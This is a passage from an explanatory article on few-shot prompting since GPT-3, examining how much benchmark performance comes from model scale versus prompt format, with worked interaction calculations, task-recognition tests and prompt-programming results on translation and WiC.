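# Few-shot prompting after GPT-3: how much comes from model scale and how much from prompt format

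## What is few-shot prompting, and what was claimed for it in 2020?

Few-shot prompting means giving a language model a few worked examples of a task in its prompt. Someone who wants to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones writes out a few reviews with their verdicts, adds the new review, and has the model continue the text. The model is not retrained. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to wide attention. It reported that GPT-3, an OpenAI model about ten times larger than any comparable language model at the time, could translate sentences, answer trivia questions and do simple arithmetic after a handful of examples. It also reported that larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones did. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the prompt's template, the choice of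 examples and their order among the factors that also affect performance. Since 2020, researchers have been trying to work out how much of the performance comes from the model's size and how much from the prompt's format.

### Language models, weights and fine-tuning

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and in GPT-3 it covers about 0.7 words on average. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. To produce text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

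The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. To set their values, a training program runs the model on real text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. Each round of adjustments is called a gradient update. Pretraining repeats these updates over a large, general body of text.

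Before GPT-3, people who wanted a model to do a particular job usually fine-tuned it, which means updating its weights by training it on examples of that job. Brown and colleagues wrote that this typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. They objected that every new task needs its own dataset, and that a large model trained on narrow data can learn accidental patterns in it, so that its benchmark score exaggerates its ability. They also noted that people can usually do a new task after a short instruction or a couple of examples.

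Prompting does not change a model's weights. The same model can sort reviews or translate French depending only on the text it receives. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning and tested it in three settings. In zero-shot prompting the model gets an instruction and no examples, in one-shot prompting it gets one example, and in few-shot prompting it gets as many as fit in its context window, typically 10 to 100. Dong and colleagues note that elsewhere in machine learning, "few-shot learning" means adapting a model's weights with a small number of examples, which GPT-3's few-shot setting does not allow. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) defines in-context learning more broadly, counting any use of earlier text to predict later text as a kind of it. Worked examples are then a narrow case alongside instructions, role play and explanations.

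### The parts of a prompt

A small prompt for sorting film reviews might look like this:

```
Decide whether each film review is positive or negative.

Review: A warm, funny film with a perfect ending.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: The cast is superb and the story never drags.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: I walked out before the interval.
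Sentiment:
```

The three reviews with answers are the demonstrations, and "Positive" and "Negative" are the label words. The prompt format consists of the instruction at the top, the words "Review:" and "Sentiment:", and the line breaks. The three demonstrations can be arranged in six different orders. The model has to classify the last review, which has no answer.

Swapping two demonstrations, replacing "Review:" with "Input:", or using "good" and "bad" as the label words would leave the task the same to a human reader. But each change gives the model a different sequence of tokens, which may change its output probabilities. No version of the prompt is neutral, since any prompt has to have some format and some order.

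Brown and colleagues made many such formatting choices themselves. For classification with two possible answers, they gave the options meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 0 and 1. They headed one set of pronoun questions "Final Exam with Answer Key". For translation with examples, they put an equals sign between each sentence and its translation, while the zero-shot version asked for the translation as a question, so going from no examples to several also changed the format.

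### How an answer becomes a score

For multiple-choice tasks, the experimenters measured how probable GPT-3 made each candidate answer as a continuation of the prompt and recorded the most probable one as its answer, so the model did not have to write anything. In the film example, if the model gives "Negative" a probability of 0.21 and "Positive" 0.03, the recorded answer is "Negative", even if another token was more probable than either.

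Many answers run to several tokens. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the procedure for these. The evaluator appends a candidate answer to the prompt, runs the model over the whole, reads off the probability of each answer token given everything before it, and adds up the logarithms:

log P(answer | prompt) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

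Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and each extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, so longer answers tend to score lower. For example, a two-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 scores 0.25, while a four-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.6 scores only about 0.13, even though its individual tokens are more probable. For most tasks, Brown and colleagues therefore compared per-token likelihoods, dividing the sum of the logarithms by the number of tokens. Under that rule, the four-token answer scores higher.

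They used a different rule for three datasets: ARC and OpenBookQA, which hold school science questions, and RACE, which holds reading-comprehension questions from school exams. Here they divided the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after a generic string such as "Answer:":

score = P(answer | question) ÷ P(answer | "Answer:")

The division removes the advantage that a phrase has merely because it is common. One ARC question asks which skin surface will warm up most when rubbed, and the options include dry palms and wet palms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns "wet palms" a probability of 0.004 after the question and "dry palms" 0.003. After the bare word "Answer:", the probabilities are 0.002 and 0.0005. The ratio is then 2 for wet palms and 6 for dry palms, so the recorded answer changes from wet palms, which is wrong, to dry palms, which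 is right.

Brown and colleagues used the rule for only these three datasets because it raised the score on a development set, a batch of labelled examples that researchers keep aside for making such choices. The open research group EleutherAI, in *multiple choice normalization*, found no other justification for it. The choice is defensible, but it means those three scores depend partly on labelled examples that never appeared in the prompt.

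Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers instead. According to Biderman and colleagues, many commercial services also withhold the probabilities that the method needs, so outside evaluators have to let the model write an answer and then extract it from the text. The GPT-3 paper used a similar approach for tasks without fixed options, such as translation. It generated text by beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at once (four, in this case), and compared the result with a reference answer.

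### The GPT-3 experiment

To study the effect of size, Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. "GPT-3" on its own usually means the largest. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from filtered web pages, and could take in at most 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words. The instruction, the demonstrations and the question all had to fit within this limit, called the context window.

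Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the comparison is fairly clean, though larger models also used more computation, and the team adjusted settings such as the learning rate for each size. No model has between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any claim about the top of the range rests on one model. All eight were also base models, trained only to predict text. The assistants that most people use today have been further trained to follow instructions, and Lampinen and colleagues observe that this has made a plain description of the task more important relative to examples.

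For each test question, the experimenters drew K demonstrations at random from the task's training set and separated them with one or two line breaks. K could range from zero to as many as the context window would hold. More demonstrations usually helped, but not always, so where a task had separate development and test sets, they tried a few values of K on the development set and used the best one on the test set.

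Because each question came with a fresh random draw of demonstrations, a reported score is an average over many selections and orders. It does not show how far the score for a single fixed prompt might differ from that average. Tuning K also required labelled examples beyond those in the prompt, so a user with only ten labelled examples could not have copied the whole procedure.

The main claim came from averaging results on 42 benchmarks that measure accuracy. Zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. Brown and colleagues took the widening gap as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning, though in the body of the paper they wrote more carefully that the gap "often" grows, "perhaps suggesting" more proficient learners. They had expected a result like this because earlier work had shown prediction error falling smoothly as models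 grew, and if in-context learning draws on skills stored in the weights, a model with more weights might have more skills to draw on.

They also warned readers not to treat the average as a "rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". A plain average combines tasks on which guessing earns very different scores, such as 50% on a balanced two-way choice, 20% on a five-way analogy question and next to nothing on a five-digit sum. A gap between two averaged curves may come from a large effect on a few tasks. The gap also doesn't show what the larger models gained from the demonstrations.

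### Recognising a task or learning it

Brown and colleagues said they could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or identified tasks it had learned in pretraining, and they used "in-context learning" to cover both. They described a spectrum. At one end, the demonstrations come from the same distribution as material in the training text. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill "entirely de novo". They expected GPT-3's place on this spectrum to vary by task. They thought translation must be learned in pretraining, since a few dozen sentences are too few to learn French from, whereas unscrambling words or using an invented word after one definition seemed to them more like new learning.

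Researchers still disagree about whether in-context learning is really learning. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that it meets the mathematical definition of learning but finds that it generalises poorly to unseen tasks. Better scores with more demonstrations cannot settle the question, because examples could help either by teaching the model something or only by making clear which of its existing skills the prompt calls for.

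Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned the spectrum into two definitions that can be tested separately. Researchers still use the distinction, for example in *Beyond Prediction* (2026), a study of which parts of a concept models recover from demonstrations.

**Task recognition** means that the model uses the demonstrations to identify a task it can already do, and then answers from its prior, that is, from what pretraining has taught it. Some authors call this task location. The inputs help, because they look like film reviews, and so do the label words, because "Positive" and "Negative" suggest sentiment. Which label stands beside which review makes no difference. Pan and colleagues write this condition as an equation:

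p(answer | new input, input–label pairs) = p(answer | new input, inputs, labels)

On the right-hand side the model has the same inputs and the same labels but no information about how they pair up.

In **task learning**, the model uses the demonstrations to learn a mapping from inputs to answers that its prior does not supply. In this case the information is in how inputs are paired with answers, and the equation does not hold.

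To test whether a model learns from the pairing of reviews and labels, an experimenter can break that pairing and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. In the random-label test, each film review is labelled "Positive" or "Negative" at random. A model that only recognises the task should score about as well as before, but one that was learning from the pairs should score lower.

The unrelated-label test keeps the pairing between reviews and labels but removes the clues to the task, by deleting the instruction and replacing the label words with, say, "foo" and "bar". The model's prior is no help in deciding which reviews are "foo", so recognition alone leaves the model guessing, and any score reliably above chance must come from the pairs. Pan and colleagues reassigned the symbols at random for every prompt, after finding that even "0" had a negative association. A harder variant, the flipped-label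 test, swaps "Positive" and "Negative" throughout, so that the model can follow the demonstrations only by contradicting its prior.

Pan and colleagues concede that success with "foo" and "bar" as labels might itself be an advanced form of recognition. The model may have recognized that the examples divide by sentiment, a distinction it learned well in pretraining, and learned from the prompt only which nonsense word goes with which sentiment. That is a new mapping under their definition, but much less than a new skill. Evidence for a new skill would have to come from tasks whose rule the model is unlikely to have encountered before.

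## What do GPT-3's own results show about size and format?

On average over 42 benchmarks, demonstrations seem to help large models more than small ones. Brown and colleagues also published each of their eight models' scores on every task, with no demonstrations, with one and with several, and the pattern across individual tasks is much less consistent. On some tasks demonstrations made almost no difference at any size. On others they helped a mid-sized model more than the largest one. Current models score far higher than GPT-3 did, so these results are out of date, but the claim that larger models make better use of a prompt started with them.

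### The interaction between size and prompt

If a prompt added the same number of points to every model, it would be easy to say how much of a score came from size and how much from the prompt. To check whether it does, take the gain from a prompt in the large model and subtract the gain from the same prompt in the small one:

interaction = (large model, new prompt − large model, old prompt) − (small model, new prompt − small model, old prompt)

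A result of zero means that both models gained equally. A positive result means that the large model gained more.

The interaction is large for LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage and needs the whole paragraph to get it right. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% with one demonstration and 86.4% with fifteen. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, scored 42.7% zero-shot and only 22.0% few-shot. The calculation is then:

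(86.4 − 76.2) − (22.0 − 42.7) = 10.2 + 20.7 = 30.9 points

With an interaction of that size, there is no single correct figure for how much of the gain came from scale, because the figure depends on which change is made first. Going from the small model without demonstrations to the large model with them raises the score by 43.7 points. Enlarging the model first adds 33.5 points, and adding demonstrations then adds 10.2. Adding demonstrations first lowers the score by 20.7 points, and enlarging the model then adds 64.4.

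The new prompt changed the format as well as adding demonstrations. In the zero-shot test, the model continued the passage. This put it at a disadvantage because the prompt doesn't indicate that the next word must end the sentence, so the model gives some probability to words that would continue it. For the one-shot and few-shot tests, Brown and colleagues replaced the last word with a blank and put the answer after an arrow. They did not report results for the fill-in-the-blank format without demonstrations, or for ordinary passages with demonstrations. The 10.2 points that GPT-3 gained and the 20.7 that the smallest model lost therefore reflect the combined effect of the format and the demonstrations.

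The one-shot scores help a little, since they use the same fill-in-the-blank format. Every model did worse with one demonstration in this format than with none in the ordinary one. Going from one demonstration to fifteen raised GPT-3's score by 13.9 points, while the smallest model's stayed at 22.0%. Brown and colleagues guessed that the models need several examples to recognise the pattern. If so, the smallest model did not recognise it even with fifteen, and the unfamiliar format only hindered it on a task it could already partly do.

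The answer also depends on which small model is compared with GPT-3. The model with 2.7 billion parameters gained 11.0 points from the few-shot prompt, slightly more than GPT-3 did, and the two models between them in size gained 8.8 each. So the interaction between size and prompt format on LAMBADA comes almost entirely from the models below 2.7 billion parameters. With demonstrations, the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored higher (78.1%) than GPT-3 did without them (76.2%), although GPT-3 is 65 times larger.

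### Tasks on which demonstrations helped a lot, a little or not at all

WebQuestions and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, and GPT-3 had to answer from memory, without documents. Using 64 demonstrations raised its score from 14.4% to 41.5% on WebQuestions and from 64.3% to 71.2% on TriviaQA. Sixty-four examples can hardly teach a model the facts needed to answer thousands of other questions, so most of the 27-point gain on WebQuestions probably came from facts that GPT-3 had learned in training but did not give in the expected form without demonstrations. Brown and colleagues similarly suggested that the questions or the style of their answers were unlike GPT-3's training data. Style could affect the score because the evaluators compared the output with a reference answer, so a correct fact in an unexpected form could count as wrong.

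Demonstrations barely changed GPT-3's score on ARC Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions. It scored 51.4% with none, 53.2% with one and 51.5% with fifty. Size made a big difference. With no demonstrations, the smallest model scored 26.6%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The table below gives the percentage-point gain from zero-shot to few-shot prompting on six tasks, calculated from Brown and colleagues' published scores. The last two columns give the interaction, first against the smallest model and then against the second largest.

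| Task | Gain at 125 million | Gain at 13 billion | Gain at 175 billion | Interaction against 125 million | Interaction against 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | −20.7 | +8.8 | +10.2 | +30.9 | +1.4 |
| WebQuestions | +3.7 | +25.3 | +27.1 | +23.4 | +1.8 |
| TriviaQA | +2.8 | +15.7 | +6.9 | +4.1 | −8.8 |
| ARC Challenge | −1.1 | +1.1 | +0.1 | +1.2 | −1.0 |
| Two-digit addition | +1.3 | +40.1 | +23.1 | +21.8 | −17.0 |
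| Three-digit addition | +0.1 | +7.0 | +46.2 | +46.1 | +39.2 |

When the largest model is compared with the smallest, the interaction is positive on all six tasks. When it is compared with the 13-billion-parameter model, the interaction is close to zero on three tasks, clearly negative on two and strongly positive on one. These six tasks are not a fair sample of the 42, and the average gap did widen with size. But the claim that "larger models are better at in-context learning" is weaker than it sounds if it holds for only some pairs of models.

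The interaction of −17 points on two-digit addition is partly a ceiling effect. GPT-3 scored 76.9% without demonstrations, so it could gain at most 23.1 points, and it gained all of them. The 13-billion-parameter model started at 15.4% and had far more room to improve. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 started at 34.2%, well below the ceiling, and the interaction between the same two models was +39 points. Differences in percentage points depend heavily on where each model starts.

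GPT-3 did badly on two tasks that involve comparing two sentences. WiC asks whether a certain word means the same thing in both sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 demonstrations, about what guessing would get (50%). Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings without success, though other people later found prompts that did better. ANLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its makers deliberately collected examples that fool language models. Guessing would score 33%, and every model up to 13 billion parameters stayed near that level with or without demonstrations. In the third of the benchmark's three rounds, GPT-3 beat guessing by roughly seven points, which closed almost half the gap to the best fine-tuned model's 48.3%. The estimated standard deviation is 1.2, so luck is an unlikely explanation. In the second round it scored 34.0%, no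 better than guessing.

Both tasks require the model to compare two pieces of text. GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, and Brown and colleagues suspected that a model that could look in both directions would do better. If so, the failure comes from GPT-3's architecture. It could equally come from the wording of the prompt, at least for WiC, where GPT-3's zero-shot score was 0%. WiC's questions have two possible answers, and always giving the same one gets about half of them right, so complete ignorance would not produce a zero. Most likely, GPT-3's answers never took a form that the scoring counted, in which case the zero is not evidence about whether GPT-3 can tell two meanings of a word apart.

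### Word puzzles and sums

To test for new learning, Brown and colleagues made up some tasks. In five of them, the model has to recover a word from a distorted version. One task puts a random space or punctuation mark between the letters, so that "succession" might become "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 recovered 8.3% of the words with no demonstrations, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with a hundred. The 13-billion-parameter model reached only 27.3% with a hundred.

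"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" concludes that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time". It argues that the model could barely do them zero-shot and that such artificial puzzles are unlikely to occur in the training text, although it cannot confirm the latter. The zero-shot failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may fail either because it lacks the skill or because the instruction did not make the task clear. A single demonstration raised the score by 37 points, and it seems to have clarified the task more than it taught the skill, since one example gives very little practice at reassembling words. The next 99 demonstrations added another 22 points, which are harder to explain as clarification.

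Spelling a word backwards is the exception. GPT-3 had to turn "stcejbo" back into "objects", for example, and it scored 0.09% with no demonstrations, 0.48% with one and 0.44% with a hundred. The rule is simple and gives exactly one right answer, whereas unscrambling an anagram takes some searching. Yet GPT-3 solved up to 40% of the anagrams in the easier of two versions. If it could learn any simple rule from a hundred examples, it should have learned this one. Brown and colleagues attribute the failure partly to tokens. A single token often covers most of a word, so GPT-3 has to work out the spelling before it can rearrange the letters. Apparently, neither the demonstrations nor the model's 175 billion parameters were enough to overcome this difficulty.

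Model size had its strongest effect on the ten arithmetic tests, each of which had 2,000 random problems phrased as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?". On two-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 76.9%, 99.6% and 100% with zero, one and fifty demonstrations, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15.4%, 73.0% and 55.5%. GPT-3 without demonstrations beat every smaller model with them, the reverse of what happened on LAMBADA. The 13-billion-parameter model also scored 17.5 points lower with fifty demonstrations than with one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each example teaches a model more about addition.

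GPT-3's accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, to about 80% on three-digit addition, 25% on four-digit addition and subtraction, and under 10% on five-digit addition and subtraction. People who have learned the school method also make more mistakes on longer sums, but not this many. GPT-3 had evidently learned something about addition, but not the full procedure.

### Did GPT-3 remember the sums?

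A model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens may have seen many of the sums before. To check, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit addition problems in forms such as "123 + 456 =" and "123 plus 456", and for their subtraction problems in the equivalent forms. They found 17 of the 2,000 addition problems and 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems, and concluded that GPT-3 could have memorised only a trivial fraction of its correct answers. They also noticed that its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is the kind of mistake one makes while calculating.

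The check covers exact problems in two written forms, so it would miss a multiplication table, a price list or a page of worked accounts. It also can't detect whether the model calculates better with numbers that appear more often in the training text.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, looked for that dependence. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so they used three open models from EleutherAI, the largest of them GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, which had learned from a public collection of text called the Pile. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile and then had the models add and multiply. The first number in each problem was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. Their measure was the difference in accuracy between the commonest and rarest tenth of the numbers:

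performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

For multiplication with two demonstrations, GPT-J got 35.9% right overall, and the gap was 77.6 points. GPT-J was more than 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23. For addition, it got 88.2% right overall, and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the least frequent numbers in these problems occur millions of times in the Pile.

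Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that had really learned to multiply would do about equally well with 23 and 24, and that the GPT-3 paper's search for exact matches was too narrow to rule out this kind of reliance on training data. They were careful not to claim that frequency causes accuracy. Small and round numbers are probably both more common in text and easier to multiply, which would produce some of the gap even in a model that calculated every answer. People are also better at 20 × 7 than at 23 × 7. Still, 77 points is a large gap to explain this way, and the difference between 23 and 24 is hard to explain by size or roundness.

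The low number of exact matches is evidence against the simplest form of memorisation, in which GPT-3 looks up a stored answer. It doesn't show how far GPT-3's arithmetic was a general skill, and nobody could repeat the frequency test on GPT-3 itself without its training data.

### What could a fiftieth example teach?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3*, criticized the few-shot results immediately after the paper came out. He worked with language models and had been an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. He did not doubt that GPT-3 was good at language, but he argued that the experiments did little to show it learning from its prompt.

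His first piece of evidence was a chart of GPT-3's average score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks that includes WiC, against the number of demonstrations. The score improved with the first demonstration and then, as he read it, stayed almost flat. Brown and colleagues described the same results as steady improvement. They reported scores of 58.2 with no demonstrations, 68.9 with one and 73.2 with 32, so the first demonstration added 10.7 points and the next 31 added 4.3 in total.

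Even the one-shot gain overstates how much GPT-3 improved. The average weights all eight tasks equally, and GPT-3's zero-shot score on WiC is 0. One demonstration raises that score to about 50%, which is no better than guessing, but this adds about six points to the average, more than half of the gain from the first demonstration.

nostalgebraist accepted that a different chart, for removing inserted symbols, was more impressive. There the larger models clearly gained more from extra examples, which is the interaction that the paper needed. He doubted that it meant much for the understanding of language in general.

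His more interesting objection concerned arithmetic. If GPT-3 learned ordinary addition from its training text, it needs to be told at most that the task is addition, and one example or the word "plus" is enough for that. If it instead has a general ability to work out the rules of an unfamiliar system from examples, many demonstrations could be useful, but it should also manage "fake arithmetics" in which the plus sign means something else. That would be a remarkable ability for a language model, and the experimenters did not test for it. They gave GPT-3 fifty correct sums instead, and he asked what the fiftieth could convey that the first 49 had not.

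The two-digit addition scores support his argument, since going from one example to fifty added 0.4 points. The three-digit scores support it less. GPT-3 scored 65.5% with one example and about 80% with fifty, though it doesn't take fifty examples to show that the task is addition. Something in the longer prompt helped GPT-3 carry out a task it had already identified. For instance, a long run of correct sums may make a correct answer more probable as the next piece of text. That would be neither task recognition in the narrow sense nor learning a new rule, and Brown and colleagues ran no test that would identify it.

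Razeghi and colleagues later tested GPT-J on addition with different numbers of demonstrations. When the question used the word "plus", accuracy was 1.6% with no demonstrations, 88.2% with two and 88.6% with sixteen. They then replaced "plus" with the symbol "#", so that the model had to infer the operation from the examples. Accuracy fell to 7.8% with two demonstrations, and rose to 9.8% with four, 19.8% with eight and 26.2% with sixteen. Examples beyond the first two therefore barely helped when the question named the operation. They helped more when it didn't, but accuracy with sixteen was still far below what two achieved with "plus". Because "#" stood for addition, which GPT-J could already do, this improvement is not evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic.

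Readers on LessWrong, the forum where nostalgebraist had posted the piece, disagreed with him. One listed eight tasks on which scores were flat or erratic for the smaller models and then rose sharply, in several cases only at the largest size. The tasks included arithmetic, removing inserted symbols, the third round of ANLI and several parts of SuperGLUE. This reader argued that if abilities can appear suddenly, a flat curve at 175 billion parameters does not show that a larger model would be unable to do the task. He also saw GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic as a sign of general ability, because text prediction seemed such an unnatural way to learn it.

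nostalgebraist replied that he had found this a fair point until he went back to the graphs, where most of the jumps looked like noise to him. Each man was right about some of the tasks. On CB, a small SuperGLUE task about whether one statement follows from another, the few-shot scores of the four models from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters were 69.6%, 67.9%, 60.7% and 66.1%, and GPT-3 then scored 82.1%. A series that wanders by nine points is weak evidence for a sudden jump of sixteen. Arithmetic is different. With 2,000 problems per test, chance variation amounts to about one point, and three-digit addition went from 8.4% to around 80% between the two largest models. That jump is real. Whether it was sudden is another matter, because the larger model has thirteen times as many parameters and there was nothing in between to test.

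The jump also doesn't show that the ability requires 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 19.6% on two-digit addition with one demonstration and 11.9% with fifty. GPT-J, which is slightly smaller, scored 88.2% with two demonstrations and nearly the same wording. Its problems were somewhat easier, since they used only common numbers and the second was never above 50, but that can hardly explain a difference of almost 70 points. The two models were also trained on different text, which is the most obvious possible explanation for the rest. Among OpenAI's models, only GPT-3 scored above 88% on two-digit addition, and GPT-J reached that level with about one twenty-ninth as many parameters.

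Few-shot scores on three-digit sums are higher than zero-shot scores, but this doesn't establish general reasoning, because recognising a familiar task would also raise them. Another reader thought it did, arguing that no weights change between the two tests, so the model must be finding the pattern in the prompt. The unchanged weights show only that the model is using something in the prompt.

In a later review of his own post, nostalgebraist took back several of his claims. He no longer cared whether the model deserved the name GPT-3. He said he had been "just wrong" to call the paper about the least interesting one imaginable on its subject, because it is worth knowing what happens when scale increases so much, even if the answer is "nothing especially novel". He still believed that larger models are fundamentally like smaller ones, but admitted he had been too confident about it. He had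 also assumed that OpenAI meant few-shot prompting only as a way to study the model, because he expected anyone with a practical problem to fine-tune. He was surprised when OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 through prompts. Prompting has since become the usual way to use a language model.

He still held that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning", or learning to learn, had caused a lot of confusion, and that too much of the GPT-3 paper went into matching what BERT, a much smaller 2018 model, could do after fine-tuning. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 with 32 demonstrations scored 71.8, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned model. In his follow-up, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), he drew a more cautious conclusion from the same results, arguing that if few-shot scores are so hard to interpret, then people do not know GPT-3's abilities well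 and should study them in more natural settings.

### What the experiment could not separate

Separating the effects of size and format requires running every model with several formats, each with and without demonstrations. Brown and colleagues ran all eight models, but generally with one format per task and setting. They came closest to the full design on the task of removing inserted symbols, where they varied the number of demonstrations and compared prompts with and without a plain-English description of the task. The description and the extra examples both helped, and both helped larger models more. This is good evidence that model size and the prompt interact on that task, but the task is artificial and the comparison covers only one change of wording.

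For everything else, a curve of scores against size reflects both what the models can do and how well one particular format suits them. LAMBADA shows how much the format can matter, because the smallest model scored 22% with blanks and arrows, about half of what it scored with an ordinary passage. GPT-3's low scores may also understate what it can do. Its 49.4% on WiC depends on the phrasings the team tried as well as on the model, and the published scores don't show how many other low results a different phrasing would have raised. Later experiments add to this doubt, because they found that even small changes in format and order can change a score substantially.

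The number of examples is easier to study, because an experimenter can vary it without rewriting the task. *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (2021) reports experiments with T5, a family of language models from Google, that varied both model size and the number of labelled training examples. Additional parameters helped whether the model had to answer from memory, as in TriviaQA, or could find the answer in an accompanying passage, but additional examples helped only when there was a passage. GPT-3's results on TriviaQA show a similar pattern, even though its examples were in the prompt. Its zero-shot score rose by 60 points from the smallest model to the largest, and the 64 demonstrations added seven.

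## Can a better prompt replace the examples or the larger model?

If examples mostly show a model which task to do, a well-worded prompt should be able to replace them. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested this on French-to-English translation with Babbage and Curie, two models that OpenAI sold access to. OpenAI did not disclose their sizes, but researchers generally assumed they were the GPT-3 models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

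### Translating without examples

Reynolds and McDonell's "simple colon" prompt consists of "French:" and the sentence to translate, with "English:" on the next line and no instruction. A second prompt gives the French phrase and continues with "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". A language model continues a text roughly as a person might have, so they looked for texts that a good translation would naturally follow.

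They also reran OpenAI's prompt format with up to ten demonstrations. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with that of a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Demonstrations | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
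| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples scored 5.4 points higher than OpenAI's format with ten examples. On Babbage, the colon prompt scored 1.6 points lower than the ten-example prompt, but the master translator prompt scored 1.4 points higher than it.

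Ten examples added 9.2 points on both Babbage and Curie in OpenAI's format, but only 0.6 points on Babbage and 0.1 on Curie with the colon prompt. Unlike the colon prompt, OpenAI's format also changes between zero-shot and few-shot, so most of the 9.2 points may come from that change, or from the examples making up for a poor zero-shot prompt.

The gain from using a larger model also depended on the format. Going from Babbage to Curie added 2.3 to 2.8 points in OpenAI's format and 9.3 to 9.8 with the colon prompt, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Someone who had tested only OpenAI's format would have concluded that doubling the model's size hardly matters for translation. Babbage with its best prompt (26.5) beat Curie with a bad one (18.7), but scored far below Curie with a good one.

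One weakness of the comparison is that the rerun of OpenAI's format scored well below the published results (24.1 on Curie with one demonstration, against 31.4 in the GPT-3 paper). Reynolds and McDonell suggest that OpenAI's service had changed or that the original experiment used settings they did not know about. This 7.3-point shortfall is larger than the colon prompt's 5.4-point lead. The published score with 64 demonstrations, 38.3, is also higher than any they achieved, and they could not rerun that test. They had the money and time for only one task. They write that simple format changes improved most of OpenAI's worst zero-shot prompts, especially for question answering, but they give no scores for those changes.

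With the colon prompt, both models scored more than five points lower with one example than with none. Reynolds and McDonell read the output and found that the model had treated the example as an earlier part of the same story and carried its meaning into the translation. Ten examples make it much clearer that the pairs are independent.

They concluded that GPT-3 often isn't learning the task from its examples, and that the examples mainly serve for task recognition, which they call "task location". This is convincing for translation, where Brown and colleagues had expected the same. It is less clear how far the conclusion applies to tasks such as removing inserted symbols, where extra examples kept helping.

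Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) agree in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that demonstrations locate a task, but they reject the conclusion that demonstrations are unnecessary, calling them "the most unambiguous and the easiest way" to prompt a model. They expect instructions to work in much the same way and cite an experiment in which even misleading instructions did little harm.

The one-example result is evidence against "unambiguous", at least for very short prompts. "Easiest" is harder to dispute, because writing a good zero-shot prompt for GPT-3 took some skill, whereas anyone with ten translated sentences could paste them in. Reynolds and McDonell themselves recommend examples for tasks that need an unusual output format or are hard to describe in words.

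### A second attempt at WiC

GPT-3 could already translate, but it apparently could not do WiC, the word-meaning test, since it had done no better than guessing. In the discussion under nostalgebraist's post on GPT-3, a reader reported that the developer Matt Brockman had "closed half the gap for WiC by prompt programming", with no fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned model scored 76.9%, so closing half the gap would mean a score of about 63%.

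Brockman's idea was to have the model write down what the word means in each sentence before deciding whether the meanings are similar. The demonstration for "The French doors admit onto the yard" and "He admitted his errors" defines the first "admit" as providing passage and the second as taking responsibility, then labels them dissimilar.

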